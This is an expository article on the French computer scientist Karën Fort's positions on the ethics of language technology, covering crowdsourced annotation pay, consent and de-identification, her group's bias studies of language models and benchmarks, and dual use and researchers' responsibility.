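# Karën Fort's public positions on the ethics of language technology

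## Who Karën Fort is and what she means by ethics

Karën Fort is a professor of computer science at the Université de Lorraine and does her research at Loria, a computing laboratory in Nancy, France. She works on natural language processing (NLP), which includes translation software, chatbots and speech recognition. Since 2011 she has also written about the ethics of the field, first about the people who prepare its data for very little money, and later about its wider effects and the duties of its researchers. She has set out her views in joint papers, interviews and many lecture slides, some only a few words long.

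### From annotation to ethics

Fort came to computing through languages. Her CV at Loria lists a year of teaching French in Russia, a master's degree in specialised translation and six years in the natural language processing (NLP) industry, at Xerox and then at the text-mining firm TEMIS. In December 2012 she defended a doctoral thesis on manual annotation, which means labelling a corpus (a collection of texts or recordings) by hand so that a system can learn from the labels.

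Fort's interest in ethics grew out of her work on annotation. While working on her thesis, she came across microwork, small paid online tasks that a platform distributes to a crowd of workers. According to Loria's profile *Karën Fort on ethics in natural language processing*, the treatment of these workers prompted her to write a paper, which began her work on ethics. The paper was a 2011 editorial on the platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, written with Gilles Adda and K. Bretonnel Cohen.

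On 22 November 2014 she organised an ATALA study day called "Éthique et TAL" (TAL is the French abbreviation for NLP, and ATALA is the French scholarly society for the field). Fort, Adda and Cohen (2016) report in *Éthique et traitement automatique des langues et de la parole* that about sixty people attended. Their text came out of the day and introduces a special issue on ethics of the journal *TAL*, which the three edited. In November 2022 Fort defended her habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral research. Her publication list at Loria gives its title as *Crowdsourcing and ethics for Natural Language Processing*.

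Fort also served on the Sorbonne's research ethics committee from 2019 to 2022, and she co-chaired the ethics committees of two large NLP conferences, EMNLP 2020 (with Dirk Hovy) and NAACL 2021 (with Emily Bender). According to the biography for a talk in Hamburg (Fort, 2021, *Ethics in natural language processing (Methods Day 2021)*), these conference committees were the first two ethics committees in the field. From 2021 to 2025 she co-chaired the standing ethics committee of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main international society for NLP. Some biographies still list her as co-chair, but ACL now lists her among past members, and the current co-chairs are Aurélie Névéol, Zhijing Jin and Min-Yen Kan.

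According to her Loria homepage at the end of November 2026, Fort runs a master's programme, a national research network in linguistics, and InExtenso, a publicly funded project on measuring bias in language models. Since 2025 she has also chaired the ethics committee of ENACT, the AI research cluster of the Grand Est region (Université de Lorraine press release, *Le cluster IA Grand Est ENACT confirme son ambition*, 2025). She is one of three guest editors of a special issue on the ethics of NLP for Computational Linguistics (2026), the field's longest-running journal. Submissions closed on 27 November 2026.

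### The pipeline as she draws it

Several of Fort's slide decks contain a drawing of how people make a language system, from the first texts to the finished application. The simplest version is in Fort (2017), *Éthique et recherche en Traitement Automatique des Langues*. It starts with a raw corpus, which is plain text with nothing added. People then label it by hand. Her example is a part-of-speech tagger, a program that marks each word as a verb, an adjective, a preposition and so on. Training one takes about 100,000 hand-labelled words. Once trained on the annotated corpus, the program can label new raw text without help. Researchers then measure its quality by comparing its output with a reference corpus, which people have also annotated by hand. The application comes last, and can be anything that gives someone access to the content of the texts.

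So human labour is needed both to train the system and to evaluate it, and that labour costs money. Fort puts the cost of the Prague Treebank, a large annotated corpus of Czech, at $600,000. On her slide, titled "The ogre is hungry!", she adds that to feed the ogre "we become employers".

Fort puts the accuracy of French taggers at about 98 per cent, or roughly one error every five sentences. This assumes sentences of about ten words; longer sentences would contain errors more often. As an example, she gives the phrase *sain et sauf* ("safe and sound"), in which the tagger mistook *sauf* for the preposition "except".

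Language models, systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict missing or following words, made the drawing out of date. In October 2021, in *Ethics and Natural Language Processing (NLP)*, Fort (2021) presented a revised drawing, marked as a draft, with a new first stage in which developers train a language model on massive language data. They then use that model and an annotated corpus to build the system they want. *Ethics in AI (NLP, in particular)* (Fort, 2026) shows the same boxes under the heading "Today's NLP".

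The fit is looser now than in 2021. In another June 2026 talk, *Interroger l'IA et ses effets*, Fort (2026) asks whether large language models are the "Swiss army knives" of NLP, since one model can chat, sort texts by sentiment and analyse grammar. Such a model can tag a sentence on request without anyone preparing 100,000 words for the purpose. But the manual work has partly moved to rating and filtering what the models produce, which Fort groups with annotation under the heading "real humans behind the curtain".

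Fort wants students to see that every box in the pipeline involves a decision somebody made. On the 2021 slides, she writes "Machine learning is not magic" above two examples of such decisions in machine translation into French: treating the masculine as neutral and looking no further than the sentence for context.

### Why NLP gets no exemption

The decisions people make all along the pipeline seem to raise ethical questions, but in 2016 this was not obvious to most of the field. Fort and her two co-editors began by observing that researchers and journalists wrote constantly about the ethics of medical research and hardly ever about the ethics of NLP. They call the conclusion that NLP raises no ethical problems "a little too obvious" and argue against it.

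1. Most scientific and technical fields, if not all, recognise ethics as an important subject.
2. NLP seems to have no feature, absent from the other fields, that would release it from the need to consider ethics.
3. The burden of proof should therefore lie with whoever thinks NLP can do without ethics, and not with those who raise the subject.

They support this by pointing to the dozens of references anyone can find on ethics in engineering, computer science and linguistics, the three fields closest to NLP. It would be odd if a discipline built from computing and linguistics escaped the ethical questions that both face. They add that NLP is already in the middle of current disputes about privacy, casual online labour and biased applications.

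This seems right, but limited. It settles who has to argue, which is useful when the default is silence, but not how much attention the field owes to ethics or to which problems. Someone who studies the formal properties of grammars, for example, could perhaps still argue that their area should be exempt. Fort and colleagues also report a different objection, from a small minority who accept that the problems exist but would leave them to official bodies or to "citizens". They reply in a footnote that scientists are citizens first.

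The subtitle of their text, "between truisms and taboos", refers to two ways people fail to think about ethics. Truisms are applications whose ethical problems everybody knows, so people repeat those problems without looking further. Taboos are applications that nobody questions, because finding the possible harm would take real introspection. Their example of a taboo is speech synthesis, which most researchers did not see as dangerous in 2016.

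### Ethics, law and integrity

Fort separates ethics from law with a slide she has reused for years. Law sets minimum standards through rules and regulations, while ethics sets maximum ones. In *Ethics in AI*, Fort (2021) sums up the contrast as having the right to do things versus "doing what is right". A researcher who complies with the law has therefore met only the minimum, and the ethical question is how much more to do. In an undated teaching deck, *Ethics in computer science*, Fort also introduces ethics as "soft law", meaning norms without binding force. The two descriptions are compatible if "soft" means that nobody enforces the norms. The contrast between minimum and maximum standards leaves out cases where a law requires something wrong, but it works well enough as a reply to "it's legal, so what is the problem?"

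She is more suspicious of the distinction between research integrity and research ethics. Integrity concerns whether researchers worked soundly and their conclusions hold, while ethics, in the narrower sense, concerns the effects of their science on society. Fort and colleagues use the distinction to sort the articles in their special issue, but say that separating the two sharply would be artificial, "even dangerous".

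Their reason is that poor practice that seems to be only a matter of integrity, a technical fault in the data, can cause social harm further down the pipeline. If annotators make mistakes in a corpus, a system trained on it learns those mistakes, especially when they are regular, because consistent errors form a pattern. The system then produces wrong results, and if its job is to match CVs with job offers, somebody loses an interview.

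Career pressure has a similar effect. The three editors write that young researchers, who need publications and citations to get hired, may fake results, reuse an unsuitable method without thinking, or choose the line of research that yields the most papers and grants despite its ethical risks. The first two are failures of integrity and the third is an ethical failure, but all three have the same cause.

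### Three theories

None of this provides a way to tell a right decision from a wrong one, so Fort turns to moral philosophy. She is modest about it, listing among the sources in her slides an online course from the University of Geneva, a few books and Wikipedia. She gives her fullest account in a summer-school lecture, *Ethics* (Fort, 2026).

Virtue ethics, which she takes from Aristotle, is about what it is to be a good person. Ordinary goods such as money or pleasure serve some further good, and the chain ends in a sovereign good that serves nothing else. People become virtuous by practice and by keeping virtuous company. The chief virtue is prudence, the middle ground between too much and too little. Fort notes two limits: Aristotle's list of virtues belongs to his own time, and prudence is not a science.

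Deontological ethics, which comes from Kant, is about what the right action is. Its principles are set in advance and hold absolutely ("you shall not kill/steal"), whatever the effects. The test of a principle is whether one could want everybody to act on it (universalisation). Fort adds two later thinkers who extend the theory, Jürgen Habermas to other people, through a respectful and equal discussion among everyone concerned, and Hans Jonas to future generations, with a duty to preserve what is fragile. From there she draws an arrow to the precautionary principle.

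Consequentialist ethics judges an act by its effects. Fort begins with Jeremy Bentham, who proposed adding up the pleasure and pain that follow from each decision, with every person counting equally. She continues with John Stuart Mill, who replaced pleasure with happiness and ranked some pleasures above others. Contemporary versions keep the principle without the arithmetic. Fort lists more difficulties for consequentialism than for any other approach. If everyone counts equally, it can be right to kill one person to save several. It is also unclear whether to maximise the total or the average, or how to count the effect of an act on the person who commits it.

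She uses the trolley problem to show that most people hold no single theory. In it, a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. She reports that in the psychologist Joshua Greene's experiments, 90 per cent would throw the switch but only 10 per cent would push a man off a bridge to stop the tram, although the number of deaths is the same. Fort does not go on to say which theory is correct. In *Éthique et Sciences participatives*, Fort (2019) promised students tools for thinking for themselves, not a ready-made solution.

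### Beyond consequences

Fort complains that researchers in her own field default to consequentialism. The habit is understandable, since researchers who worry about a technology tend to list its risks, and risks are consequences. In the 2016 special issue, for example, Anaïs Lefeuvre-Halftermeyer and seven co-authors present a grid that separates risks to the individual from risks to society, and they try it out on a voice system for warehouse workers.

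Fort and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that consequentialist approaches dominate the work they cite. They say it would be premature to call this the best framework for NLP, or even to assume that the community has thought through what adopting it would imply. In support they cite two books about research in applied linguistics, one for a criticism of consequentialist ethics that they say echoes the trouble with Mechanical Turk, and the other for a case where the framework runs into difficulty over data and bias. They do not spell out either argument, so the passage is more a warning than a refutation. A few lines later they recommend judging research case by case, on its results and applications, which itself sounds rather consequentialist.

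Fort's 2017 slides show more clearly what the alternative might look like. In them she sorts the field's problems into consequentialist and deontological ones. Under consequentialism she puts applications that threaten privacy, such as the automatic identification of "opinion leaders", and aids for disabled people that may reduce their users' autonomy in the long run. Under deontology she puts tools that perform less well than people believe, data that researchers take from the web "more or less legally", and the use of piecework platforms to produce annotations. The deontological list is mostly about researchers' conduct and hardly covers the later effects of their tools.

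*Éthique et traitement automatique des langues* (Fort and Amblard, 2018) develops that list into a diagram. Fort presented it in Nancy in July 2018 with Maxime Amblard, a colleague at Loria. They start with an almost empty frame, with production on one side and use on the other. They then add the actors: data producers, researchers and engineers, and users, with firms and governments around them. Finally, they add the data that pass between these actors and attach questions to each transfer.

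They ask whether the people who produced the data consented and who owns the result, citing a news story about Baidu, the Chinese technology company, cloning voices. They also ask whether those people knew they were producing data at all. Users often do not, and since their data are used to improve the tool, they become producers too, which blurs the line between production and use. Other questions are whether a published result is an evaluation or an advertisement, and whether consent is "really informed" when it consists of accepting Google's terms of use. The last two additions are traceability, the ability to follow data back to their origin, and time, which everybody in the diagram needs.

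Fort later labelled this "a deontological, systemic view", and in 2026 she still lists it among the "very few" systemic approaches to the subject. It is systemic because the diagram starts from the relations between people and covers the stages before any application exists, whereas a risk grid assesses what a finished application may do. The deontological part is clearest in the voice-cloning case. If the clone never harms anyone, a consequentialist has little to object to, but it still matters whether the speaker agreed.

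A consequentialist could reply that respect for consent has good long-term effects and so belongs in the calculation. Fort and Amblard do not address this reply, and they never write the duties out as principles or test them as Kant would. This may be partly because the French *déontologie* also means a profession's code of conduct. The 2016 text translates it as "professional ethics" in its English keywords. Much of what Fort calls deontological is closer to this sense than to Kant, because it concerns what a decent researcher owes to the people along the pipeline.

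Near the end of the talk, Fort and Amblard return to the taboos and contrast them with "totems", the subjects that the field likes to be seen discussing. Their totems are reproducibility, bias in machine learning (gender bias in particular) and the transparency of algorithms. Their taboos are traceability, *déontologie* itself, and the conditions in which people produce language resources, to which they add in brackets "researcher as employer". Two years earlier, Fort and her co-editors had counted casual online labour among the problems that everyone knows. Apparently such labour was easier to discuss as a fact of the modern economy than as something that researchers themselves used.

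## The people affected: annotators, data subjects and users

Fort argues that every stage of the language technology pipeline raises ethical questions because every stage involves people. Some label the data, some wrote or spoke the words in it, and others use the finished system or live with decisions based on its output. Her argument about annotators is the most developed.

### Annotators

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk to the public in 2005. A "requester" sets a price for each task, and the workers, known as Turkers, choose which tasks to do. Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011), in *Amazon Mechanical Turk*, give the example of five US cents for translating a sentence. They searched the ACL's archive in November 2010 and found 86 papers whose authors had used the platform. It could cut the cost of a corpus to about a tenth of the usual.

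Many researchers assumed that the low pay did no harm, because they took Turkers for students or stay-at-home mothers with time to fill. Fort and her two co-authors checked this against the little that was known about the workers. Over 500,000 people had registered, but far fewer were active. In one survey, 1,000 Turkers reported doing between 138,654 and 395,106 tasks a week in total. A tracking website counted 700,000 tasks a week on the whole platform. Its creator suggested multiplying this by 1.7, to include tasks that came and went within an hour, and by 5, because several people did the same task. That gives 5.95 million tasks a week, which would take between 15,059 and 42,912 active workers. These figures are less precise than they look, since the multipliers are one person's guess, but the workforce was clearly much smaller than the word "crowdsourcing" suggests. The busiest fifth,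 at most about 8,600 people, did 80 per cent of the tasks.

Mechanical Turk workers earned less than $2 an hour on average. Twenty per cent said the platform was their primary source of income and 50 per cent said it was a secondary one, while leisure mattered to only 30 per cent. Those who used it as their primary source did more than a third of all tasks. Fort and her co-authors conclude that the work is labour, at least for this group, and call the platform an "unregulated labor marketplace". Workers cannot bargain collectively, have no practical way to complain about a requester, and may not be paid for work they have done properly.

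The survey is partly consistent with the other view. *Creating Speech and Language Data With Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Callison-Burch and Dredze, 2010), a paper favourable to the platform, breaks down the survey's answers by country. Respondents could give several reasons, and 40 per cent of American Turkers said that the tasks were fun, though someone can enjoy a task and still need the money. The same paper praises an experiment that collected 21,000 labels for just over $25. The Turkers put in more than 140 hours, so they earned about 18 cents an hour.

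Fort and colleagues explain the low pay as an example of the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Requesters cannot tell careful workers from cheats, so they offer everyone a low price. Careful workers then leave, and newcomers who do not yet know better replace them. Fort and colleagues reject the more obvious explanation, that too many people wanted the work, because requesters had trouble finding workers for large jobs or for particular languages.

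Fort and her co-authors also worry that funding agencies, once used to Mechanical Turk prices, may refuse to pay for annotation done any other way. The paper recommends better annotation tools, platforms with guaranteed minimum pay, and games in which players annotate text. Fort has built several such games, and her Loria homepage lists ZombiLingo, whose players annotate syntax. Players are unpaid, but nobody depends on the games for income.

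Fort has said that researchers who use Amazon's Mechanical Turk "become employers". Amazon presents itself as a neutral clearing house and leaves everything else to the two parties, so the researcher designs the task, sets the price and decides whether to pay. At least one university's lawyers refused to let grant money go to Mechanical Turk in case long-serving Turkers claimed employee status and health benefits. In her June 2026 lecture, Fort said that Amazon's licence treats Turkers as independent workers who should declare their income and pay their own social charges. She called this "illusory" at Turkers' rates of pay and said that it loses states revenue. She also noted that French law forbids payment by the task, with rare exceptions.

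#### Two replies

Chris Callison-Burch, co-author of the favourable 2010 paper, later built a tool to help Turkers find better-paid work. Mechanical Turk showed them the price of a task but not how long it would take, so they could not work out an hourly wage. *Crowd-Workers* (Callison-Burch, 2014) describes a browser extension that times each task and a website that ranks tasks by estimated hourly pay. In a pilot, the 65 Turkers who had completed more than 100 tasks earned a median of $7.85 an hour.

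The paper does not cite Fort, so it is more a practical answer to the problem than a reply to her. It does make one of the same criticisms, that Turkers have no appeal when a requester rejects their work. The tool's information helps the workers who find the better-paid tasks first, but it would raise pay in general only if low-paying requesters then had trouble finding workers. The pilot figure probably overstates what people typically earn on the platform, because the extension timed only the tasks themselves and the participants included some of Callison-Burch's own students.

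The second reply came from a co-founder of the French platform Foule Factory, who commented on an article for the CNRS, the French national research organisation, in which Fort had criticised crowdsourcing. Fort reproduces the comment in her 2017 slides. Foule Factory accepted only French contributors and capped their earnings at €3,000 a year so that nobody would depend on it as a main income. It asked clients to pay at least €10 to €15 an hour on average. Workers could contest a refused task with one click, and the platform banned clients after three warnings.

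These rules address most of the 2011 complaints. In her rejoinder, Fort draws on posts from a workers' forum to question whether they worked. She grants that a sudden rush of workers after a television programme probably caused some of the trouble. But she doubts that the platform, which had too few tasks for its workers, would discipline the clients who supplied them. She also asks how it defined the hourly rate, which is a good question because the platform paid by the task. Barraud de Lagerie, Gros and Sigalo Santos (2020), three French social scientists, put the usual payment on such platforms at a few euro cents. At five cents a task, a worker must finish one every 18 seconds to make €10 an hour. The cap also has a drawback, since it prevents dependence by limiting what a willing worker can earn.

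#### Pay since then, and the silence

Later measurements mostly support the 2011 paper. A Pew Research Center survey found that about half of Turkers made less than $5 an hour and that a quarter relied on the platform as their primary income. In 2018, *Data driven analysis of workers earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* reported median earnings of about $2 an hour, with only 4 per cent of workers earning more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted far more of the work. The result depends partly on how one counts unpaid time, such as time spent searching for tasks or doing work that a requester rejects. Fort's 2026 slides still give a figure below $2, but it comes from a study published in 2019 and is weak evidence about pay today.

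The work has changed since then, and Fort now also points to workers in Kenya whom OpenAI employed to find and remove ChatGPT's faults. In Loria's profile, she describes their job as cleaning up "our intellectual waste".

In the abstract of a talk, *Éthique et TAL* (Fort, 2022), Fort complains that people stopped discussing the pay of click workers after it became an obvious problem. She says attention moved to bias in language models, and that this hid the hardest questions. A year later, in *Éthique et TAL* (Fort, 2023), she goes further and says that nobody in the field questions the use of microwork any more, although the problems remain.

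"Nobody" is an exaggeration. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) cites the 2011 paper and addresses a related problem, the work Turkers must do to build the record of approved tasks that many requesters demand. The 2011 paper also reached social science, where Williamson's *On the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* uses its figures to warn researchers that they are probably surveying many of the same people. Fort's complaint is more convincing as a description of ordinary practice, in which researchers can know about the problem and cite it without changing what they do.

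### Data subjects

Unlike annotators, data subjects may not know that research is taking place. Fort's answer is consent, which appears three times in her list of things students should remember. In *Ethics in NLP*, she takes her first conditions from the Nuremberg Code of 1947, the rules on human experiments that followed the trial of Nazi doctors. People must be capable of consenting, be free from coercion, and understand the risks and benefits.

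She then adds two practical conditions for consent. The first is that "there is no consent if no decision is made", so a pre-ticked box does not count, and default settings matter a great deal. The second is that people must be able to withdraw at any time, as the GDPR, the European data protection law, requires. She is more skeptical of the GDPR's special protection for sensitive data such as health records. Her slide on it has a question mark after "specifically protected", and the slides that follow are titled "exceptions", "exceptions again", "exceptions again again" and "exceptions again again again".

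Text that researchers collect from the web in bulk can hardly meet this standard. Withdrawal is especially difficult, because deleting a text from a corpus does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

A common way round the problem is de-identification, which means removing names and other details that could identify people. Programs do well on the usual measure, which combines how many identifying details a program finds with how many of its deletions are correct. Fort gives a score of 95 per cent in 2017, but she still calls the task impossible by definition. In her example, from a corpus of speech recorded in Orléans, a speaker mentions that their father founded the largest ophthalmology practice in the town. The sentence contains no name, address or date, but anyone who knows Orléans could work out who the father is, and so who is speaking.

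A program that looks for names will miss this, because the information comes from ordinary words combined with what people in the town know. Deleting the sentence would solve the problem, but a careful editor would have to delete every similar remark too, which would remove much of what makes the recordings worth studying. Removing names still stops a casual search, but it doesn't allow a researcher to honestly promise a speaker anonymity, and this affects what the speaker has consented to.

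Another solution is to have a language model write artificial texts that resemble the confidential ones. Fort works on this with colleagues in medicine, where hospitals cannot share patient records freely. She and her colleagues found new problems in the artificial records when they counted the men and women in them.

### People judged by systems

Fort (2023), in *Éthique*, questions the common defence that biased systems only mirror society. She asks where the training data come from, whether the web is representative of society, and who writes on it. She writes that the decisions to train a system on unbalanced data and not to test it on darker skin or different accents "were MADE by people (who had the power to do so)".

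Fort distinguishes two kinds of harm, following work by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues. Representational harm is ignoring a group or portraying it negatively, as in the sentence "women are useless with computers". Allocational harm is denying people something, as when a system advises against hiring a woman named Marie as a computer scientist. Most of the bias research Fort has co-authored measures representational harm.

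#### Sentence pairs and cover letters

*French CrowS-Pairs* (Névéol, Dupont and colleagues, 2022), which Fort co-wrote, adapts an American test for stereotypes to French. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". The researchers check which sentence a model assigns the higher probability. They translated 1,467 pairs and added 212 new ones from volunteers on a citizen science website. One of the new stereotypes is that people from Lorraine have a ridiculous accent. Awkwardly, the American team had collected its sentences through Mechanical Turk.

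A score of 50 means a model has no overall preference. On the French pairs, the four models scored 59.3 (CamemBERT), 55.9 (FrALBERT), 53.7 (FlauBERT) and 50.9 (mBERT, a multilingual model), according to Fort's slides. Scores also varied by category. FrALBERT scored 81.3 on sexual orientation but 40.3 on physical appearance, where it preferred the less stereotyped sentence more often than not. Some categories contain fewer than a hundred pairs, so those scores are rough. A later project extended the test to seven more languages, and Fort, Alonso Alemany and colleagues (2024), in *Your Stereotypical Mileage May Vary*, report that results are hard to compare across languages and cultures.

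Models that write whole texts need a different test. In *Évaluation automatique des biais de genre dans des modèles de langue auto-régressifs*, Ducel, Névéol and Fort (2024) had seven models write 52,000 cover letters in French. French marks gender in many adjectives and participles, so a program can detect whether the applicant is a man or a woman. Masculine letters were twice as common as feminine ones, and in a set of 2,500 Italian texts, masculine texts were eight times as common. When the prompt did not give a gender, the models tended to write as a woman for hairdressing and as a man for computer science. According to Loria's profile, they also exaggerated the real imbalance between men and women in these professions.

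Both studies' findings about particular models are now dated. The sentence-pair test suits an older type of model that fills in missing words, and developers have since replaced the systems that generated the cover letters.

#### Clinical cases

*"Women do not have heart attacks!"* (Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues, 2025) examines artificial patient records, which are closer to a situation where bias could injure someone. The researchers further trained seven language models to write clinical cases in French, had them write cases for ten disorders, and used a program to detect each patient's gender. They then compared the results with how common each disorder is among men and women. The models produced too many male patients. When the prompt gave no gender, they wrote eight times as many heart attack cases about men as about women.

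Men do have more heart attacks than women, so an equal split of cases would also be wrong. The paper discusses what an ideal set of cases would look like and concludes that the fairest strategy is to state the patient's demographic details in the prompt. A person, rather than the model, then has to choose the proportions. This would not help when a user forgets to specify a gender or does not know that it matters.

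#### The benchmarks themselves

In 2026 the group studied the tests that developers use to rank language models. *Les benchmarks sont une source de biais des LLM*, by Ducel, Digoin-Caparros and colleagues, with Fort as last author, examines three popular benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions on 57 subjects), CommonSenseQA (everyday reasoning) and MGSM (school mathematics). Five authors labelled more than 15,000 questions by hand, and the four who labelled a shared sample agreed well with one another.

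In MMLU they marked 207 of 14,028 questions as stereotyped, or 1.48 per cent. In CommonSenseQA they marked 105 of 1,140, but that count includes questions that merely require knowledge of the United States, such as which state Ann Arbor is in. In MGSM they marked one. They also found that masculine words made up 63 per cent of the gendered words in MMLU and 77 per cent in CommonSenseQA, and that over 90 per cent of the people quoted in MMLU are men.

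The stereotype count is open to dispute because about half of the MMLU cases are quotations. One is a passage from ancient China on the duties of wives, followed by a question about how women should behave according to the passage. An examiner could reasonably ask this in a history exam without endorsing the answer. The authors recognise that the views belong to the people quoted, but say that somebody still chose to include them.

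The factual errors are harder to defend. Eight of 21 MMLU questions about HIV contain mistakes. In another question, about the length of an embryo 28 days after conception, the answer options range from one to four centimetres, but the correct length is about four millimetres. In CommonSenseQA, 49 per cent of the test questions have some defect, often more than one acceptable answer, so a model can lose points for a correct answer.

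Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, had already found gender, religious and geographic bias across a wider range of benchmarks, so the problem is not limited to these three. But neither finding proves that benchmarks make models biased. This is plausible because developers tune their models to score well and sometimes train on the questions. Proving it would require comparing models with and without exposure to the biased questions, and the 2026 audit examines only the questions. The French title states that benchmarks are a source of bias, while the English title is phrased as a question.

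#### From tests to harm

These studies test language models and do not follow real people. They do not show whether users have read the sentences to which a model assigns a high probability, or whether the gender bias in generated cover letters affected who got a job. The skewed clinical cases could lead a doctor to miss a woman's heart attack, but that depends on what people build from them and how far doctors trust it. Fort cites work showing that bias scores taken inside a model do not track bias in applications, so the scores alone cannot establish whether an application is safe or has harmed anyone.

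Fort's InExtenso project covers both bias inside models and bias in their use. Ducel and colleagues mention a proposal to evaluate systems by their real effects, for example in clinical trials. Until such evidence exists, they recommend more caution in using language models, especially at large scale and in sensitive settings. The tests support this modest recommendation because they show that bias exists, although nobody has yet measured its effects.

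### Speakers left out, and shared resources

Some people are affected because the technology hardly works in their language. In Loria's profile from late 2024, Fort says that language models work well for English and, to a lesser extent, about 50 other languages out of some 7,000. She calls the results "very poor" for Breton and for Sami, which is spoken in northern Europe. She gives no measurements, and newer models may handle more languages well, but most languages have far less training text than English.

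Researchers help to hide the gap when they don't say which language they studied. Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022), in *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, examined nearly 14,000 papers from two conferences and found that 30 to 40 per cent of those at ACL did not name the language. Readers usually assume an unnamed language is English, so a result for English can pass for a result about language in general. Fort has worked on the gap directly, through projects that ask speakers of Alsatian and Guadeloupean Creole to annotate their own languages. But in *Éthique et TAL* she warns that the field talks about linguistic diversity while paying too little attention to what speakers need, which may not be a chatbot.

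Language technology may also harm people who already use it. *Code-switching as a Bias Indicator in LLMs* (Ducel, Névéol and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' answers to prompts in one language with their answers to prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Spanish, as many bilingual people do. The researchers saw a potential for harm to Indian or Hispanic people in about a quarter of more than 84,000 pairs of answers.

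The widest group is everyone who shares the energy and water that models consume, including people who never use one. Fort calls the effect "catastrophic" in Loria's profile, and says that society will soon have to choose between hospitals and data centres. She offers no figures for that choice, and it is better read as a warning than as a forecast. In her slides, she cites a well-known 2019 estimate of the carbon emissions from training, but notes that it is much too low because it covers only one of four sources of emissions. She also questions the defence that developers train a model once and everyone then reuses it.

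## Dual use and the responsibility of researchers

Most of the harms Fort documents, such as underpaid annotation and biased output, come from the ordinary production and use of language technology. Dual use is a separate problem, in which someone uses research or a tool for a harmful purpose its makers did not intend. Fort has written less about dual use than about annotators, and much of what she says about it concerns what researchers are responsible for and what they would need to act on that responsibility.

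### What counts as dual use

Definitions of dual use vary. European export rules apply the term to anything with both civilian and military uses. In the 2016 paper that Fort cites on the subject, Dirk Hovy and Shannon Spruit use it for the unintended consequences of research. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues object in *Thorny Roses* (2023) that this definition leaves out malice. They define dual use as the malicious reuse of things that researchers developed without harmful intent.

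Their definition excludes accidental harm, such as a translation system that treats men and women differently because of its training data. It also excludes tools that are harmful by design, such as software that predicts which offenders will commit another crime, because they consider its main use harmful. Courts that buy such software presumably disagree, so the classification depends partly on who makes it. In *Ethics in natural language processing*, Fort (2021) similarly calls automatic sentencing an ethically questionable use of NLP.

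Amblard (2016), in *Pour un TAL responsable*, describes a €220,000 contract that the French government advertised in 2008 for monitoring opinion about education and research. It covered 2009, a year of large protests in those sectors, and one aim was to detect opinion leaders and whistleblowers online. Amblard points out that the task was scientifically attractive because it required extracting meaning from texts of any length on any subject. If a linguist had developed the method for other reasons and a ministry had then used it to watch protesters, that would be dual use, but a researcher who took the contract would have known the purpose from the start, so the same program would not be dual use in that case.

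But nobody can foresee every use. In her June 2026 lecture at Sciences Po, Fort illustrates this with a hairdryer, which people also use to loosen glued PVC pipes. She takes the point from the sociologist Madeleine Akrich, who argues that users take part in innovation by putting tools to new uses. If that is right, researchers are responsible at most for looking for the uses they could reasonably foresee.

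### The missing red line

In the slides for her 2023 talk in Marseille, Fort listed subjects that the field discusses and what it leaves out of each. She wrote that the field discusses dual use but not the red line that must not be crossed. The same complaint appears in another, undated deck.

The complaint seems fair. A researcher can discuss dual use by listing the risks at the end of a paper and then publish it unchanged, whereas a red line would mean not doing some of the work. Similarly, researchers who use the checklist that Kaffee and colleagues propose consider whether anyone could use their research for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation, but no answer requires them to stop.

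Fort also doesn't say in either deck where the line should be, and her June 2026 slides on the ethics of AI don't include the complaint. The closest thing to a proposal is in her 2017 slides, where she reproduces a survey respondent's wish for an open-source licence that would forbid military use. She lists it under "proposals, suggestions" without saying whether she supports it.

Fort and her co-editors have at least described how a field might decide what research to restrict. They compare NLP with the life sciences, which restricted research on human cloning when the technique was mature and people were talking about trying it on humans. They say this was an objective judgement about results and applications, not an ideological refusal of something that might one day be possible. They want NLP to assess its own risks in the same way.

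*Thorny Roses* summarises Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope's case against banning areas of science: countries rarely agree on a ban, laws go out of date, and nobody can tell in advance which advances will have harmful applications. These are good reasons for caution, but they apply more strongly to banning a line of research than to banning a use. Fort wouldn't have to predict where the science will lead to say, for example, that NLP researchers should never build systems that sentence people.

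### Withdraw or stay?

The 2016 text also considers cases where researchers' refusal may change nothing. A powerful organisation, such as the police or a large technology company, decides that a technique is useful. It may steer research towards the technique through funding, or simply announce that it will use it whatever researchers think. Fort and colleagues see two options. Researchers can move to another subject, which leaves the field open to abuse and to scientific impostors, or they can stay to expose the technique's limits and curb abuses, knowing that others may divert their work.

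Their hard case is forensic voice identification, which compares a recording from an investigation with a suspect's voice. Speech researchers have long argued about its use in court. A mistake can help convict an innocent person, and a jury has little way of judging the method for itself.

Withdrawal keeps researchers from contributing to something they think is wrong, which matters on a deontological view regardless of the consequences. But it would do little to prevent harm here because, by assumption, the police will use the technique anyway. The court would also lose the witnesses best able to explain how often the technique fails. A collective refusal might achieve more, but only if the police could not find the expertise elsewhere.

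Staying in the field has produced at least one public warning. In 2003 Jean-François Bonastre and several other speech researchers published a paper on identifying people by voice, subtitled "A Need for Caution". But developers can also use a study of where their method fails to learn what to fix. The presence of respected scientists may also make the method look more reliable than it is.

Fort and her co-editors do not choose between staying and leaving. Staying seems the better option for voice identification in court, since the main danger is error and better research can reduce it. A researcher has a much stronger reason to leave when the work is detecting opinion leaders for a government, because the purpose is the problem and a more accurate tool would do more harm. The editors add that project-based funding increases the outside pressure on researchers by splitting research into small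 topics and intensifying the race to publish.

### What researchers said in 2015

Fort also tried to find out what her colleagues thought. In *Yes, We Care! Results of the Ethics and Natural Language Processing Surveys*, Fort and Couillault (2016) report two online surveys from 2015, one for French speakers, which 102 people finished, and one international, which 200 finished. Her co-author, Alain Couillault, had led the drafting of a French charter on ethics and data.

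| Question | French survey | International survey |
|---|---|---|
| Are you responsible for the uses of your tools? | 75.5% yes, 23.5% no | 52.5% yes, 44.5% no |
| Have you ever refused a project for ethical reasons? | 40.2% yes (refused or limited) | 23.5% yes |
| Do you know a way to raise the alarm about a major ethical breach? | Not asked | 34% yes, 63% no |
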